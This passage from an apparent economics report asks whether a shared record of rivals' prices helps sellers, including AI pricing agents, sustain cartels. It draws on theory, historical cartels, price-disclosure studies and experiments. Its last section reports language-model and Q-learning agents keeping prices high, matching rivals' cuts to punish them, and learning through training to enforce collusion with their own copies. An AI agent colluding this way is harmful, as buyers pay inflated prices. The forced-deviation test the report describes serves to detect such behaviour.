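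Either way, it gives up $3,000 in every later week. The earlier formula, with L = 1, is δ ≥ g/(g + d). Without the log, the northern shop holds back if δ is at least 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. With the log, δ must be at least 3,900/6,900, or 0.565. The southern shop needs 0.533 in both cases, because it is most tempted to invade when its own region is quiet. So the log raises the lowest δ at which the two can collude from 0.533 to 0.565.

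The log gives these shops nothing in return, since each already knows its own market and would notice a rival entering it without the log. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem covers such markets. It requires that each firm always notice when another enters its home market, and that each need to know only that market's past demand and its own costs to set its price there. Firms must also know each other's costs so that they can punish as harshly as possible, although a variant of the theorem covers hidden costs. Under these conditions, and a technical one about how the signals combine, seeing more of each other's prices and sales never lowers the δ that firms need to sustain the full monopoly profit, and can raise it.

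These assumptions rule out both ways that information helps a cartel, so the theorem cannot show that openness usually weakens collusion. The effect may also be small. Sugaya and Wolitzky give formulas for a market where half the regions are always busy, so firms can see total sales without learning which regions are busy. Suppose there are ten firms, each producing at no cost for its home market and at a cost of 1 for any other. Demand at price p is 4 − p in a busy region and 3 − p in a quiet one, and a region has a 90 per cent chance of staying as it was. The formulas then give 0.79 as the lowest δ that supports collusion if firms see only the total, and 0.82 if they see everyone's prices and sales. Firms that discount only for interest, with a weekly δ of about 0.998, could collude in both cases.

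### Why a partly open log may suit a cartel best

If a firm can fail to notice an invasion, a vague log can help the cartel more than an exact log or no log. Sugaya and Wolitzky show this with two firms and a log whose precision affects both how well a firm can judge demand in the other's market and how likely a firm is to detect an invasion that wins no customers.

With a perfectly precise log, an invader knows what price will win the market, so it is never exposed without winning customers. With no log, it may guess wrong and win no customers, but then nobody finds out. The lowest δ that sustains collusion is the same in both cases. With an imprecise log, an invader can guess wrong and still be caught, which makes collusion easier to sustain. An approver who asks for a vaguer log as a precaution could therefore strengthen the cartel.

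A third party that controls what sellers learn can help them collude even more. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study sellers of identical goods who learn about demand only from a shared pricing algorithm. To maximise the sellers' profit, the algorithm reveals the exact level of demand when it is low, but above a certain level it reveals only that demand is high. Sellers then cannot tell when demand is highest, which is when undercutting would be most profitable. At every level of demand, prices are at least as high as they would be if the sellers could observe demand directly, so giving these sellers the full data would help buyers.

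More patient sellers need less of this protection. In an example from the 2018 paper, two sellers face demand that takes one of two levels with equal probability. Exact news of demand maximises the cartel's profit if δ is at least 2/(3 + x²), where x is the low level divided by the high one. This threshold is 0.561 if high demand is a third above low demand, and it never exceeds two-thirds.

### When full openness suits the cartel best

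In many ordinary markets, a cartel does best when its members can see everything. *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) proves this for markets with two properties. Firms must earn at least as much from steady behaviour as from behaviour that varies around the same average, and variation must never reduce the gain from cheating. The cartel's best plan is then to do the same predictable thing in each period. A firm considering cheating learns nothing new from a record of past prices, because it already knew what the others would do, but the others can use the record to detect any departure from the plan.

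Two textbook cases qualify if the firms are alike and demand is linear and doesn't change. In the first, the firms choose how much to produce. In the second, they set prices for somewhat different products and must be patient enough to make the harshest punishment credible. Headphone shops that sell to the same customers are much closer to the second case than to the regional cartel.

*Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) gives a condition under which no form of secrecy is better for two players than full openness, provided that a mediator can advise each player privately. Enough patience alone can satisfy this condition. In one game the paper constructs, players with a discount factor δ of one-sixth do better when they see less, but the condition holds once δ reaches 0.76.

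### Cartels that hid their members' figures

The makers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, ran a European cartel in the 1990s. At meetings about the Italian market, they passed round a calculator and each entered its own sales, so they saw only the total. Each company could work out its own market share but not the others'. They had also listed sixteen major customers and agreed to freeze each company's share of sales to them.

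Other cartels used intermediaries. Four plasterboard producers gave their figures in confidence to a consultant, who returned only the total. The makers of copper plumbing tubes, whose cartel ran from 1988 to 2001, at first reported their deliveries in each country to one person, who put them in a spreadsheet. From 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau, which sent back totals without individual companies' figures. So this cartel shared less detail as its methods became more sophisticated. It also protected its members' home markets, and until at least 1995 it was easy to spot a member selling in another's home market because every country required its own certification label on the tubes.

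Sugaya and Wolitzky, who assembled these cases from European Commission decisions, think their model may explain them. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided the market by region or customer, as did 10 of the 20 others they compared. This difference is far too small to be statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that companies may hand over figures more willingly if their rivals will not see them. Sugaya and Wolitzky reply that some intermediaries audited their members' books, so those cartels did not depend on willingness alone.

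These cartels still relied on monitoring. They kept the information that exposed an invasion and hid the rest. When there are only two sellers, however, even totals reveal each seller's sales to the other, since each can subtract its own. *Information exchange in cartels* reports that Japan's competition authority refused for this reason to let the country's two makers of titanium sponge exchange even totals.

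### A bidding ring that kept the winning bid secret

In the Japanese town of Kumatori, a ring of building contractors took turns winning public contracts. The others bid slightly more than the member whose turn it was, usually by about 1 per cent. In August 2006 the town auctioned a housing project about 17 times the size of the ring's usual jobs. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court records to describe what the ring did differently.

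The contractor due to win had the project plans collected from the other four bidders, which made it hard for them to estimate costs. On the day of the auction, an organiser showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen but did not reveal the winning bid. The chosen contractor bid 630 million, and the next lowest bid was 705 million. According to the court, the organisers left this gap so that the others could not guess the winning bid.

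A simplified version of Kawai and colleagues' model shows why this works. Suppose the job costs 500 million yen, the town will pay at most 640 million, and a member caught cheating loses future profits worth 80 million. If the other members know the winning bid, that bid cannot safely exceed 580 million. If it were 600 million, another member could bid just below it and make almost 100 million, which is more than the 80 million that member would lose.

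Now suppose the designated winner draws its bid at random and keeps it secret. A member that cheats by bidding 600 million wins only if the secret bid is higher. If that happens 80 per cent of the time, the cheat makes 80 million on average, which equals what it loses by cheating. The ring can set the odds so that the expected gain from cheating equals the loss for every bid between 580 and 640 million. The winning bid then averages about 625 million, and the winner's average profit rises from 80 million to 125 million.

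When Kawai and colleagues fitted their full model to the ring's bids, they estimated that a random, secret winning bid could raise profits by about 56 per cent. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that costs are 75 per cent of the most the town will pay. The court records describe such secrecy for only one auction.

The ring hid the bid only until the auction was over, so a log of past bids would not have revealed it in time to help a member cheat. Such a log would have helped the ring. The town published every bid after each auction, which exposed any member that tried to cheat and failed to win. Kawai and colleagues show that if the town had announced only the winner and the winning bid, hiding the bid would not have helped the ring, and prices could have been lower.

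Another change in auction rules also suggests that cartels depend on monitoring. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, studied a cartel whose buyer began to award contracts partly on subjective scores. Winning bids fell significantly, in ways ordinary competition could not explain. Using a model, they attribute the fall to weaker monitoring, which made it harder to keep cartel members in line.

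### What people do when they can see rivals' profits

Sellers may also respond to a log in ways that these models leave out. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had groups of four people choose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. Groups whose members could see each other's output and profits competed harder, partly because some members copied whoever had earned the most. When everyone sells at the same price above cost, the largest producer earns the most. Copying that producer therefore raises total output and pushes the price down.

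Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (2002), Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans expected groups of three to collude more if members saw each other's output but not profits, because they could then follow whoever set the best example for the group without knowing who had earned the most. The results largely matched this prediction.

Competition through imitation may also be short-lived. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Friedman, Huck and colleagues showed people their rivals' output and profits over 1,200 rounds. Within 50 rounds, the price had fallen almost to cost. After about 100 rounds, output began to drop, and by the end most pairs were close to full collusion. The participants were human, but a software agent that changes its price every minute would get through 1,200 rounds in 20 hours. If a log seems to increase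 competition in a short trial, that is therefore weak evidence that the effect will last.

### A test for a particular log

An approver should start by assuming that a log helps the cartel, and look for an exception only if the agents serve separate regions or customers. If they compete for the same buyers, the calculations in the previous section apply unchanged.

If the market is divided, the approver should next find out how quickly a seller would notice an invasion without the log. This matters for the northern headphone shop because the log raises its gain from a well-timed invasion by 30 per cent, but may also shorten the time before the southern shop responds.

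| Weeks before the southern shop responds without a log | Northern shop's lowest δ without a log | Its lowest δ with a log and a response after one week | Effect of the log on its temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.565 | Increases it |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.565 | Reduces it |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.565 | Reduces it |

Even one extra week's delay in noticing an invasion outweighs everything the northern shop learns about its rival's busy periods. A log is therefore likely to weaken a cartel that divides up its market only if sellers would notice an invasion almost at once without the log, as when a large customer stops ordering.

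To estimate the gain from better timing, the approver can forecast each seller's sales twice from past data, once with only what its rivals already know and once with the log's entries added. The highest forecast in each case gives g at the most tempting moment. If the entries hardly change the forecast, the log does not make cheating more attractive. If they change it more than that, the approver can solve δ^L ≥ g/(g + d) for the lowest δ for every seller, using each value of g with its matching delay. The highest result in each case is the lowest δ at which the whole cartel holds.

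Even a log that raises this limit breaks up the cartel only if the agents' actual δ lies between the old limit and the new one, which are 0.533 and 0.565 for the two regional shops.

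## Learning from markets where prices were published

Theory can show when a log would help a cartel, but not how often this happens. The best evidence comes from markets where governments published sellers' prices or made sellers publish them, usually hoping to lower prices. Prices fell in some of these markets, but around one Danish city they rose by at least a fifth within three months. The sellers were all ordinary firms, not AI agents.

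### Danish concrete

In October 1993 Denmark's antitrust authority, the Competition Council, decided to publish individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete. The law at the time required it to promote competition through the greatest possible transparency, and the Council expected builders to use the figures to shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the effects of publication.

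Mixed concrete normally keeps for only about two hours in a lorry, so plants rarely send it more than 20 miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but usually fewer than five could serve any one customer. The two largest producers, Unicon and 4K, had almost identical list prices in each region, but rivals could learn little from these because every seller gave customers confidential discounts. In the published figures, the discounts averaged 25 to 26 per cent off the list price for a weak grade of concrete used in house foundations, and 27 to 31 per cent for a stronger grade used in staircases.

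The Council collected invoice prices for these two grades from 18 plants in three regions. It published each plant's list price, average price paid and average of the five lowest prices, all for the first month of each quarter. The figures were about three months old when published. Those for January 1994 appeared on 8 April, and those for April on 5 July.

From January to October 1994 the average price of the two grades rose by 19 per cent, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. The average price then levelled off. The increase was largest around Aarhus, Denmark, where four plants with three owners supplied almost the whole market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. Early in the period the four plants' prices varied by up to 30 per cent around their mean, but by the end they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent. The lowest prices also rose towards the average,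 so sellers had stopped giving their largest discounts.

The timing of the price increase fits the release of the figures. Sellers could not have seen any figures before 8 April, and prices that month had risen only a little. By July they had reliable information on two quarters of previously secret discounts. The three-month delay did not prevent the increase, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that firms can tolerate long lags if they discount future profits only for interest.

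Prices rose much less in the other two regions. Copenhagen had more plants, and the Council's figures covered only half of them. In Northern Jutland the plants in the sample were so far apart that each may have been a local monopoly. Publication therefore had the greatest effect where a few sellers competed for the same customers and the figures covered nearly all of those sellers.

The Council stopped publishing in 1996. It acknowledged that actual prices had moved closer to list prices, but only because actual prices had gone up. In 1997 the Danish parliament passed a new competition law that no longer emphasised transparency.

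### Whether something else raised the price of concrete

Danish construction was recovering from a recession, and the country produced almost 20 per cent more concrete in 1994 than in 1993. Albaek and colleagues found no sign that prices rose because producers could not keep up with demand. Production was still lower than in 1991. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, producers had used only about 41 per cent of their plants' capacity and 62 per cent of their lorries'. Firms short of lorries in one region could also have brought them in from another.

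Costs do not explain the increase either. Wages and energy prices hardly changed between 1993 and 1994, and cement, the most important ingredient, became cheaper.

National figures might have missed a building boom confined to Aarhus, so *Supplementary Materials for "Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?"* (1997) compares the floor area of new building projects in the county with that in the whole country. Between the first and second quarters of 1994, floor area rose by 75 per cent nationally but by only 23 per cent in the county.

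This is good evidence against the obvious alternatives, but the study has serious gaps. The Council had some prices from before January 1994 but refused to release them, so the researchers could not check whether prices were already rising. They also had no prices from regions where the Council published nothing, and no figures for each firm's costs. Their evidence on Aarhus consists of four plants' prices on seven dates.

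The study also does not show that sellers feared punishment. Publication could instead have raised prices by making discounts more expensive for sellers, since a builder who reads that someone else got 35 per cent off may demand the same. Price data alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from collusion. In either case, publication would be the cause, and buyers would have been better off without it.

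Albaek and colleagues also considered why the producers' trade association had not circulated prices itself. The association told them that its members did not report their sales prices to it. The researchers suggest that such reports would not have been credible without costly checking, because a member giving secret discounts would have reason to lie about them. The Council would probably also have objected to the association circulating prices. By collecting and publishing invoice prices, the Council gave the producers reliable figures that they could not easily have obtained on their own.

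Something similar may have happened on American railways after Congress required them to disclose the terms of individual freight contracts. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies of grain shipments, by Fuller, Ruppel and Bessler (1990) on the Plains and by Schmitz and Fuller (1995) on the Corn Belt. Both concluded that freight rates rose because disclosure made tacit collusion easier. Albaek and colleagues do not report how large the increases were, so these studies support only the direction of the Danish result.

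### Chilean petrol stations

Chile introduced price disclosure in stages, which gave researchers the comparison that the Danish study lacked. In 2012 the government began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The region around Santiago joined in March, and the rest of the country followed in groups between April and July.

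Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used data from six cities between 2010 and 2013 to compare stations in regions that had joined the disclosure scheme with those in regions that had not. Disclosure raised margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes) by an average of 9 per cent, or about 6.5 pesos a litre.

The estimate stayed between 8 and 11 per cent whichever city was left out, and the increase was similar across the four main brands. The main weakness is that the six cities joined in only four groups, all within five months, which left little time to compare them. The result held when Luco used statistical methods suited to a small number of groups.

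Changes in margins varied widely around the average, from a rise of around 12 per cent in the poorest areas to a fall of 4 per cent in the richest. Luco had data from a smartphone app that recorded where people were when they searched for petrol prices. In areas where people searched a lot, margins rose less or fell. Once Luco controlled for searches, income no longer had a statistically significant effect, so the richer areas may have done better because more drivers there compared prices.

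This part of the evidence is weaker than the average result. The app's data did not separate drivers from station managers checking on their rivals, and drivers may have searched more because they expected prices to change. Margins also rose with searches when search was rare, and fell only once it was common.

Even so, the sellers gained more than the buyers. Luco estimated that the average station made about US$27,000 in extra profit in 2013. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save between $8 and $38 a year by going to the cheapest station nearby instead of choosing one at random.

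Collusion can also take much longer to develop than it did in Chile. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report their next day's prices to the authorities every day. Luco cites research by Byrne and de Roos, who found that the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to run an effective cartel. This is another reason not to rely on a short trial of a log. Recording transaction prices for several months before the log opens and admitting sellers in stages would also provide a comparison for later prices.

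### German fuel and Israeli supermarkets

Since September 2013, German filling stations have had to report every price change to a central database, which passes the prices to smartphone apps. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German prices with those in France, where stations had been reporting their prices since 2007. Disclosure lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. After five months, the effect settled between 1 and 2 per cent for both fuels.

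These percentages look small next to Chile's because they are shares of the whole pump price, which is mostly tax and oil. A 2.7 per cent fall from €1.60 a litre is about 4 cents, while stations' margins on petrol had averaged about 8 cents.

For the period before disclosure, Montag and colleagues relied on prices that users had reported to an app. Stations might have reported their own prices only when those prices were low, which would make earlier prices look lower than they were and the estimated fall smaller than the true one. A comparison with 26 other EU countries, based on official weekly prices, confirmed the findings.

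The German policy gave sellers little new information. The large oil companies already required stations under their brands to check local competitors' prices several times a day and report them. Drivers had known much less, so the database mainly helped them.

The difference between the two fuels supports this explanation. Diesel drivers drove almost twice as far each year as petrol drivers, so they had more to gain from finding a low price. Before disclosure, they had reported 64 per cent more prices to the app per car. Petrol drivers therefore had more to learn from disclosure, and the price of petrol fell further, although the same stations sold both fuels. The effect became stronger when some Bavarian radio stations later began broadcasting the cheapest local prices.

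An Israeli law that took effect in May 2015 required supermarket chains to post online the price of every item in every store. The heads of two chains had opposed it, arguing that it would help chains coordinate their prices. For *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2019) hired a survey firm to record prices before the law took effect. They followed 69 products in 61 stores belonging to five chains.

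They compared these prices with four sets of prices that the law did not affect, or that shoppers could already see:

- the same products in the chains' online shops
- other products whose prices Israel's consumer council already published
- products in a chain of drugstores exempt from the law
- products in small grocery shops, also exempt.

Each comparison has a different weakness. The online shops, for instance, might have changed their prices for unrelated reasons. But all four gave consistent results. Prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent more in the supermarkets than in the comparison groups, mainly in the more expensive chains and in stores with little local competition. Each chain also began to charge much the same prices in all its stores.

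Few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites. Shoppers instead learned how the chains' prices compared from the news, because journalists could now compare them easily and often did. Discount chains then cited these surveys in their advertisements as credible evidence that they were cheaper. Ater and Rigbi found that the chains used such advertisements more in weeks when prices fell. A cartel would also have had to coordinate thousands of prices and include discount chains that were gaining customers by being cheap.

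### Why buyers' use of the information matters

| Market | What sellers learned | How buyers used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Rivals' secret discounts | Not measured | Prices up 19% |
| Chilean petrol | Rivals' pump prices, within minutes | Heavily in some areas, little in others | Margins up 9% on average |
| German fuel | Little they did not know | Through apps and radio | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8% |
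| Israeli supermarkets | Rivals' prices for every item | Through news and advertisements | Prices down 4–5% |

Luco's model includes both effects. Two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road. Some drivers know both prices and choose the better deal, while the rest split equally between the stations. As in the earlier calculations, faster detection of price cuts helps the stations sustain a higher price. If more drivers know the prices, a price cut attracts more of them, so cheating becomes more tempting and the price falls. When stations start using a price website faster than drivers do, prices rise at first and may fall later.

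Montag and colleagues use a model, based on work by the economist Hal Varian, that shows how much informed buyers can gain when sellers compete. In the model, N sellers with zero costs sell the same fuel. A share φ of drivers know every price and buy from the cheapest seller. The others stop at a random station and buy if the price is no higher than v, the most any driver will pay.

A seller can always charge v and serve only its share of the uninformed drivers, which earns it v(1 − φ)/N. Lower prices may attract the informed drivers too, but competition for them removes any extra profit, so v(1 − φ)/N is what each seller earns on average. Since every driver buys one unit, the average price is the sellers' total profit:

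average price = v(1 − φ).

Suppose disclosure informs a random fifth of all drivers. If 15 per cent already knew every price, 32 per cent now do, and the average price falls from 0.85v to 0.68v. If 30 per cent already knew, the informed share rises to 44 per cent and the average price falls from 0.70v to 0.56v. The price falls more where fewer drivers were informed beforehand, as with petrol in Germany.

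But informed buyers do not always make collusion harder. Suppose the sellers in this model collude at v, so each earns v/N. A seller that cheats by charging slightly less wins all the informed drivers and gains φv(1 − 1/N), but loses φv/N in each period once the others respond by competing. Both amounts are proportional to φ, so the longest delay the cartel can tolerate does not depend on how many drivers are informed. In this model, buyers who compare prices benefit while sellers compete, but they do not make an existing cartel less stable. In Luco's model, they can lower the cartel's price because the stations differ and a larger price cut attracts more of the informed drivers.

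The evidence from South Korea is less clear. Luco cites two studies of a system there that disclosed petrol prices. One found that stations' markups rose slightly as smartphone ownership grew, and the other found that they fell. Owning a phone is a poor measure of whether someone compares prices, so an approver should ask how many buyers would consult a log before choosing a seller.

*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes roadside signs on an Italian motorway that showed drivers the prices at the next four stations, so they could compare prices with almost no effort. Luco reports that a study of price signs on Italian motorways found that margins fell by an average of 20 per cent.

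### When one firm loses access

The studies discussed so far concern prices that buyers could see. In Australia, five large petrol retailers shared prices through a private platform called Informed Sources, which was close to a log that only competitors can read. Each retailer uploaded the prices at all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see all the others' prices, but drivers could not.

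The Australian competition authority took the platform's operator, Informed Sources, and the retailers to court in 2014, alleging that the retailers used the platform to propose price increases and monitor one another's responses. In a December 2015 settlement, Coles, one of the retailers, agreed to leave the platform when its contract ended the following April. Informed Sources agreed to sell its data to others, including developers of apps for drivers. The authority expected both changes to increase competition.

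Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that margins rose instead. In a 2023 version of the study, they estimated that margins in Melbourne rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its four rivals, increases of around 50 per cent. The platform had sent people to record prices at Coles stations, so the rivals could still see most of those prices every day. Coles probably could not follow its rivals' prices nearly as closely. Offering data to app developers made almost no difference to drivers, because the apps available to them hardly changed.

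The researchers' explanation is that Coles could no longer react quickly, so its rivals could count on its price staying where it was. They illustrate this with two stations at opposite ends of a road, where driving from one to the other costs the equivalent of 8 cents a litre. If the stations set their prices at the same time, each charges 8 cents above cost. If one sets its price first and cannot change it, it charges 12 cents above cost because it knows the other will respond with a higher price too, and the other charges 10 cents above cost. The first station's share of drivers falls from a half to three-eighths, but both stations make more profit.

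The price data support this explanation. Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles, jumping and then falling as stations undercut one another. After leaving the platform, Coles changed its prices much less often and waited longer to cut them after each jump. Its margins had been falling to zero by the end of each cycle, but now they stopped at about 5.5 cents. In surveys of Melbourne drivers, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2017. The researchers estimated that Coles's profits rose by 4 per cent and its rivals' by 38 to 77 per cent.

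Coles left the platform nationwide, so the researchers had no city where it stayed to compare against. They compared prices before and after its departure, in a period without other major changes in the market. Coles's pricing changed in March, a month before its contract ended, possibly because it lost access to the data early. These points leave some room for doubt, but the new pattern lasted more than two years, and the same thing happened in Sydney.

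The opposite happened in Keppo and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, where prices fell when one agent could no longer see its rival's. A likely reason is that their agents set prices simultaneously in each period, so neither could respond to the other until the next period. In Melbourne, Coles's rivals could see its price and respond the same day. If agents that share a log can change their prices at any time, cutting off only one of them as a precaution may raise prices. The Australian case does not show what would happen if all the agents lost access at once.

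### Market features that predict harm

The OECD note lists five features of a market that make sharing information more dangerous.

| Feature | Higher risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | A few of similar size | Each seller's profit depends more on what the others do |
| Product | Uniform | Sellers can compare prices directly and agree more easily on what to charge |
| Demand | Stable | Even old or combined figures show what rivals are probably doing now |
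| Entry | Slow or costly | Newcomers are less likely to undercut a high price |
| Existing transparency | Low | The shared information tells sellers more that is new |

The concrete market in Aarhus had nearly all of these features. There were three owners, each grade was a uniform product, new competitors rarely appeared, and discounts were secret. Demand was the exception, because construction was recovering from a recession.

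Publishing fuel prices in Germany lowered them, even though a few large companies dominated the market and the product was uniform, because it gave drivers information that sellers already had about their rivals. An approver should therefore look closely at who already has the information.

Unstable demand protects against collusion less than the table implies. It makes old or combined figures harder to interpret, but in the earlier calculations, an up-to-date log of each seller's sales or prices helped stabilise collusion most when demand was erratic.

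The five features also leave out buyers. The OECD note suggests that AI agents may search, compare prices and negotiate on behalf of consumers, which could make information useful to buyers who would never visit a comparison website. That benefit depends on what the agents can read. German drivers and Israeli shoppers learned current prices that they could pay the same day. Danish builders learned what other customers had negotiated three months earlier, and no seller had to offer them the same terms. A log of past private sales is closer to the Danish case, even if buyers can read it.

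## Testing whether AI agents use the record to punish price cuts

AI agents may use a record of rivals' prices differently from the people who ran the concrete, petrol and grocery firms. Some agents punish price cuts, some ignore them, and some charge high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Researchers can tell these cases apart by making one agent cut its price in a copy of the market and comparing what its rival then charges with what the rival charges in the unaltered market.

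### High prices that nobody enforces

Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market. Each unit costs a seller $1, and customers drift towards whoever is cheaper instead of all switching at once. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about $1.93.

Tran and Yu put two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, in this market. The copies charged a median of $8.60, earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit and did not respond to each other's price cuts. Their prices were high because the model was bad at pricing, though anyone who saw only the prices might have suspected a cartel.

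Training removed this error, but the model learned to add a fixed 50 cents to its cost. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it repeats the choices that earned the most, and had the model play against copies of itself. The 50 cents was close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, the competitive markup became $4.73, but the model still added 50 cents.

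Larger models can get stuck too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested a four-seller version of the market, where the monopoly price is $2.05. When all four sellers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they always opened at $3, and in 4 of 20 runs they stayed there. In those runs, each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

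Software can even settle on a high price without seeing any rival. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which try several options and track each one's average earnings. In its model, two sellers each choose between a high price and a low one. Both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one, but a seller earns the most by undercutting the other.

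Suppose both sellers run the same bandit algorithm with no random choices. They start out alike, so they choose the same price in every period, earn the same profit, and never observe what undercutting would earn. Each compares the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low price, and settles on the high price. Algorithms that keep making random choices sometimes undercut each other, earn more when they do, and end up charging the low price. Neither kind of algorithm receives a rival's price as input, so closing a log could not change what they charge.

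### What earlier studies could show

Calvano and co-authors (2020) introduced the simulated market, in which pairs of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, competed on price. Each program based its price on what both sellers had charged in the previous period, so it had in effect a log one period long. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both later returned to the high price.

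Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, margins rose in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other. However, we cannot tell from margins what one station would have done if the other had cut its price, and software that reacts quickly to rivals can raise prices without punishing anyone, as the petrol retailers in Melbourne showed.

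Fish and co-authors then put agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in Calvano's market. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and let them keep notes. Prices rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars. Each agent's price also tended to follow its rival's previous price, which was part of the evidence that the agents punished price cuts.

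Tran and Yu found that this last measure can mislead. They told another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to care only about the current period's profit, which left it no reason to punish. Its prices still followed its rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had.

### The forced-deviation test

Tran and Yu's test builds on Calvano's experiment. Suppose two agents have settled at $1.81. The researchers then do the following.

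1. They save the whole market, including past prices, both agents' notes and the random numbers that will shape their next choices.
2. They copy it. In the copy, they force one agent to charge $1.63, a cut of 10 per cent, for a single period. In the original, it charges whatever it would have charged anyway.
3. They let both versions run on, with the agents free to choose again.
4. They compare the other agent's next price in the two versions. If it charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole 18-cent cut, which counts as a response of 1.
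5. They compare the cheating agent's profits over the next several periods to see whether the cut paid.

Since both versions use the same random numbers, the price cut should be the only cause of any difference. In practice, this depends on where the model runs. In tests with no price cut, the two versions gave the same answer 94 to 98 per cent of the time when the researchers ran the models on their own computers, but only 23 to 45 per cent of the time when they used models through OpenAI's service. These mismatches make the results noisier but do not bias them.

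Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about this period's profit lowers its price when a rival does, because it is losing customers. At $1.81, it would cut its price by about 8 cents, a response of 0.43. An agent's response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than such a seller's and the cheat does not gain.

Tran and Yu add three checks. They rerun the test with agents told to care only about the current period, since these agents should not punish. They multiply all the prices by ten, because a real strategy would scale with them and a habit might not. They also test agents told to punish, to make sure the test can detect punishment. One of these, Qwen3-8B, responded by 1.72, and its rival lost more than two periods' competitive profit by cheating.

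### Which agents punish

| Agents in the two-seller market | Profit above the competitive level | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 44% | 1.30 | No |
| GPT-5.2, following instructions | 14% | 1.01 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its price | 50% | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats (first of nine runs) | 49% | 1.00 | No |

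The Q-learning programs punish price cuts most strongly. For each cent that one cuts, the other cuts 1.3 cents. They also cut their prices by almost as much when a rival raises its price, so they react to any departure from the usual price, not only to price cuts. They needed 2.5 million periods of training to learn this. A shop that changed its price every minute would take almost five years to complete that many periods, so its owner would have to train the program in a simulation first.

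The same kind of program did not punish cheating in the trading market described in the opening section, where traders collude by holding back their orders. The programs came close to the cartel's level of trading, but when one cheated, its rival never reacted. They had stopped placing large orders after random price movements made some of those orders look unprofitable.

Language models given written instructions but no special training rarely punish price cuts. Tran and Yu tested nine in the pricing market. Six open models charged average prices between $1.59 and $2.39, and two others, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, stayed near the competitive price. None of these eight showed convincing signs of punishing price cuts, but some wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses. An agent's notes are therefore poor evidence of how it will act.

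The exception was GPT-5.2, which matched a 10 per cent price cut in full. A seller maximising its current profit would have followed about 37 per cent of the cut. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight pairs reached prices typical of a cartel, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. One of those pairs settled at $1.81, and its notes included a rule to match any price cut in the next round but not to go lower.

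The researchers restarted that pair with the same price history and notes, but changed one sentence in the instructions so that only the current period's profit counted. The agent's response to a price cut fell from a full match to 0.40. The agent could still read the record and its own plan to match price cuts, but it no longer had a reason to carry out the plan. An approver therefore has to test agents with the instructions their owners will use, and test them again if those instructions change.

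Trained agents can earn a cartel's profits whether or not they punish price cuts. In one experiment, Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a program that always copied the model's last price. The model learned that undercutting was unprofitable and kept its price high. When two copies of the trained model played each other, both charged $2. But neither had learned to respond to a price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting the other.

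In another experiment, the training rival undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The model learned to match these cuts because doing so won back customers. Two copies of this model also charged $2 and earned almost the same profit, but now each matched the other's cuts. Although the researchers had trained the model only to do well against a rival that undercut it, it could now enforce a cartel with its own copy. The same could happen when competing firms deploy the same model.

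This happened in only four of nine training runs. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. The punishment was also weak. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, cuts of 10 per cent were profitable in only some runs, and cuts of 20 per cent were not profitable. Testing only one size of cut could therefore give the wrong answer.

When the researchers paired a model that matched price cuts with one that did not, only the matching model could deter cheating. They could identify the matching model only because each agent took a turn at cheating.

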